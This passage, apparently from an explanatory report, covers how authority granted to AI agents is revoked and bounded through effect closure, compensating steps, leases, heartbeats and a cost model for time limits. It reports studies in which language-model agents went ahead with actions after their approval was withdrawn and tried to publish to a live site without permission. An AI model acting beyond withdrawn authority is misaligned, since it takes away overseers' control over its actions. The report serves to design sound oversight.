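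The word "one" keeps a service from combining facts from different approvals. Suppose a manager approves a laptop at $1,440. The price rises to $1,500, so she gives a second approval and later withdraws it, but she forgets to withdraw the first. If a service checked separately for a live approval and for an approval at the current price, the order would pass both checks, even though the manager no longer approves a $1,500 laptop. Santos-Grueiro's rule rejects the order because neither approval meets both conditions.

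Similar failures have occurred in real products. He found 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five it stayed in effect after the facts behind it had changed.

He also tested whether five language models would respect the withdrawal of an approval when their instructions stated the rule. Without notice of the withdrawal, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Telling the agent that its authority has ended therefore helps, but the service still needs its own check.

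In a set of programming tasks, agents lost permission to publish to the live site. A service that checked only whether the code was unchanged accepted all 12 unauthorised attempts to publish there, while one that also checked authority accepted none. In 11 of those 12 cases, the agents then published to a test site, which their instructions named as an alternative and for which they had separate permission. The added check took less than a thousandth of a second on average. It can't account for facts the policy leaves out, stop actions that bypass the service, or prevent the release of information the agent has already passed on.

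Some services give the firm no way to make the last check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, asks when a service can truthfully report that work it authorised earlier can no longer have an unwanted effect. He calls this *effect closure* and traces six routes from authorisation to effect through four widely used systems. Three of them failed in different ways:

- **GitHub**, where programmers store and review code. A reviewer approves one version of a change, but someone can replace it before the agent merges it. GitHub's own interface can refuse a merge if the version has changed, but the MCP tool he tested had no such option.
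- **NATS**, which passes messages between programs. It can report that no messages are stored or pending while a program that has already received one is still about to act on it.
- **Kafka**, which stores streams of records. Every server had applied a revocation, yet a request that one of them had approved earlier could still add a record.

Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka treated a revocation as complete once every server had applied it. He discovered the mistake when he paused an approved request and released it later. He then added a gate that blocks new requests under the revoked authority and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting that the authority has ended. The gate fixed the problem without blocking unrelated requests, but he tested it only on a fixed set of servers and one kind of write. He chose the six routes for variety, so they don't show how common these failures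 are.

Effect closure doesn't require all work to stop. If a merge can go through only with the reviewed version, it can safely finish after the grant has ended. For most purchases, the firm needs to know that nobody can place new orders and that no earlier request can produce an unwanted order. It can still accept delivery of a laptop it means to keep.

### Half-finished work

At 10:00 on 9 April, the agent's work is in several different states:

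| Unfinished item | What the firm can do | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A draft order that the agent hasn't sent | Delete it | Edit its own records |
| An order that the supplier accepted at 9:58 | Cancel it, or return the laptop | Cancel or return that one order |
| A delivery of a laptop that the firm is keeping | Let it arrive | None |
| An email telling the supplier to expect more orders | Send a correction | Send one email |

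Deleting the draft leaves no trace outside the firm. Cancelling the accepted order is a *compensating step*, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. It may incur a $50 fee. Programmers sometimes plan a long job as a *saga*, with a compensating step for each stage. If the job stops partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the finished stages, usually in reverse order.

Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work that needs its own authority. The grant a firm has just closed may have contained the power to cancel orders, so the firm needs a narrow grant for winding down, like the one suggested earlier for a cancelled project. It should draw up the new grant after the old one has closed and the services have reported what they accepted. Otherwise, the new grant may omit an order placed at 9:59. The new grant should name the order number and expire when the refund arrives.

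A compensating step can fail too. If the supplier has already shipped the laptop and refuses the return, the agent should pass the problem to a person.

Sometimes stopping at once does more damage than continuing for a few minutes. The clinic that moved two thirds of its appointment records ended up with two incomplete systems. Its agent could have copied the records in batches of 100, then finished the current batch and noted where it had stopped when its authority ended. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes such choices in a general design. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the system can narrow the agent's powers, defer a step until a condition is met, or roll back a change. Tallam built and tested only the core of the policy engine, so the evidence doesn't yet show how well these choices work in a full system.

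### When the signal never comes

The successor might decide that the purchase is over but forget to record it. No message then goes out, so reliable delivery doesn't help, and the authority lasts until the time limit ends it.

One way to keep that limit short is a *lease*, which gives authority for a brief period and lapses unless somebody renews it. If the laptop agent has a one-hour lease and a signal is lost, the agent keeps its authority for at most an hour after the last renewal. As with any short-lived credential, whoever renews the lease has to check that the purchase is still open. A service whose clock runs slow will honour a lease for too long. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the service has a trusted time source and allows for a stated margin of error.

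A *heartbeat* is a regular message showing that a program is still running. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes tying a helper's credential to its parent's heartbeats. A service can check that the latest heartbeat is recent using a stored key and its own clock, without contacting a central server. According to *Always-On Agents*, the helper's authority then expires within a provable period after the parent stops. This handles a crash or a lost connection well.

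Heartbeats from the laptop agent show only that the agent is running, and it could keep sending them until June. The purchasing system should send them instead, and only while the register lists the purchase as open.

The firm also has to decide how long an agent can go without making contact. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 missed heartbeat intervals, or 150 seconds with a heartbeat every minute, which allows for one lost message and some delay. If the agent makes contact again, the protocol restores its status. This makes sense for a display of which agents are running, but a renewed heartbeat shouldn't revive a grant that has ended.

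Explicit revocation can make a large difference for website certificates, which can remain valid after their owner gives up the domain name they cover. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) found that revoking a certificate shortened this leftover period by a median of 82 days, or 92 per cent. Without revocation, the certificate lasted until it expired. The paper also counted 4,842 such leftovers in Maven Central, a public library of software packages, with a median age of 3.5 years.

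### How long the time limit should be

The following illustrative model balances the harm of ending authority too early against the harm of ending it too late. Its figures are invented.

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of task durations, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a task is over by time *x*. Each hour of lingering authority costs *c*, and cutting off unfinished work costs *K*. A share *q* of endings produce a signal that closes the grant at once. The rest leave it open until the limit, *T*. The expected cost per task is:

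> cost(*T*) = *c*(1 − *q*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* + *K*(1 − *F*(*T*))

The first term is the cost of authority that lingers after a missed signal, and the second is the cost of cutting off tasks that run past the limit. Extending the limit slightly adds lingering time for every task that has finished without a signal, at a rate of *c*(1 − *q*)*F*(*T*). It also saves the tasks that would finish in that extra moment, at a rate of *Kf*(*T*). The best limit is where the two are equal:

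> *f*(*T*)/*F*(*T*) = *c*(1 − *q*)/*K*

Suppose durations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 8 hours, which means that many tasks are short and a few are very long. Then *F*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*T*/8), and the equation becomes:

> *T* = 8 × ln(1 + *K*/(8*c*(1 − *q*)))

If cutting off a task costs as much as 20 hours of lingering authority, so that *K* = 20*c*, the results are:

| Share of endings signalled | Best limit | Tasks cut off |
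|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 29% |
| 50% | 14 hours | 17% |
| 90% | 26 hours | 4% |

Better signals justify a longer limit, because fewer finished tasks have to wait for it. But a firm that relies on its signals is more exposed if they fail. With *c* at $10 and *K* at $200, the expected cost per task is:

| Limit | If no signals arrive | If 90% arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $100 | $62 |
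| 26 hours | $191 | $26 |

Raising the limit from 10 hours to 26 saves about $36 per task when the signals work and costs an extra $91 when they fail completely. The longer limit is therefore worse on average if the chance of complete failure is above about 28 per cent.

In the model, the firm knows how long its tasks take, every hour of lingering authority does the same harm, and cutting off a nearly finished task does as much harm as cutting off one that has barely begun. Signals are no more likely to fail on long tasks than on short ones, and nobody extends the limit. Several of these assumptions will often be wrong. For example, a budget owner is more likely to leave during a long task, and her departure may be why nobody reports its end.

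Durations may also not follow such a smooth curve. The formula doesn't apply to the earlier task that took nine days in one run out of ten and three in the rest, but the firm can compare three-day and nine-day limits directly. If *c* is now the cost per day of lingering authority, the nine-day limit is better when *K* is more than 54*c*(1 − *q*). Without signals, the longer limit is better only if cutting off a run costs more than 54 days of lingering authority. If 90 per cent of endings are signalled, the threshold falls to 5.4 days.

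Making a grant easy to extend changes the best time limit more than any of these refinements. Suppose the agent can save its work and ask for more time, so that reaching the limit costs $20 instead of $200. In the exponential example, the best limit falls from 10 hours to 1.8 with no signals, and from 26 hours to 10 with 90 per cent signalled. The agent should state in its request what remains to be done, because the successor might approve a bare "Allow two more hours?" for a purchase that has already finished.
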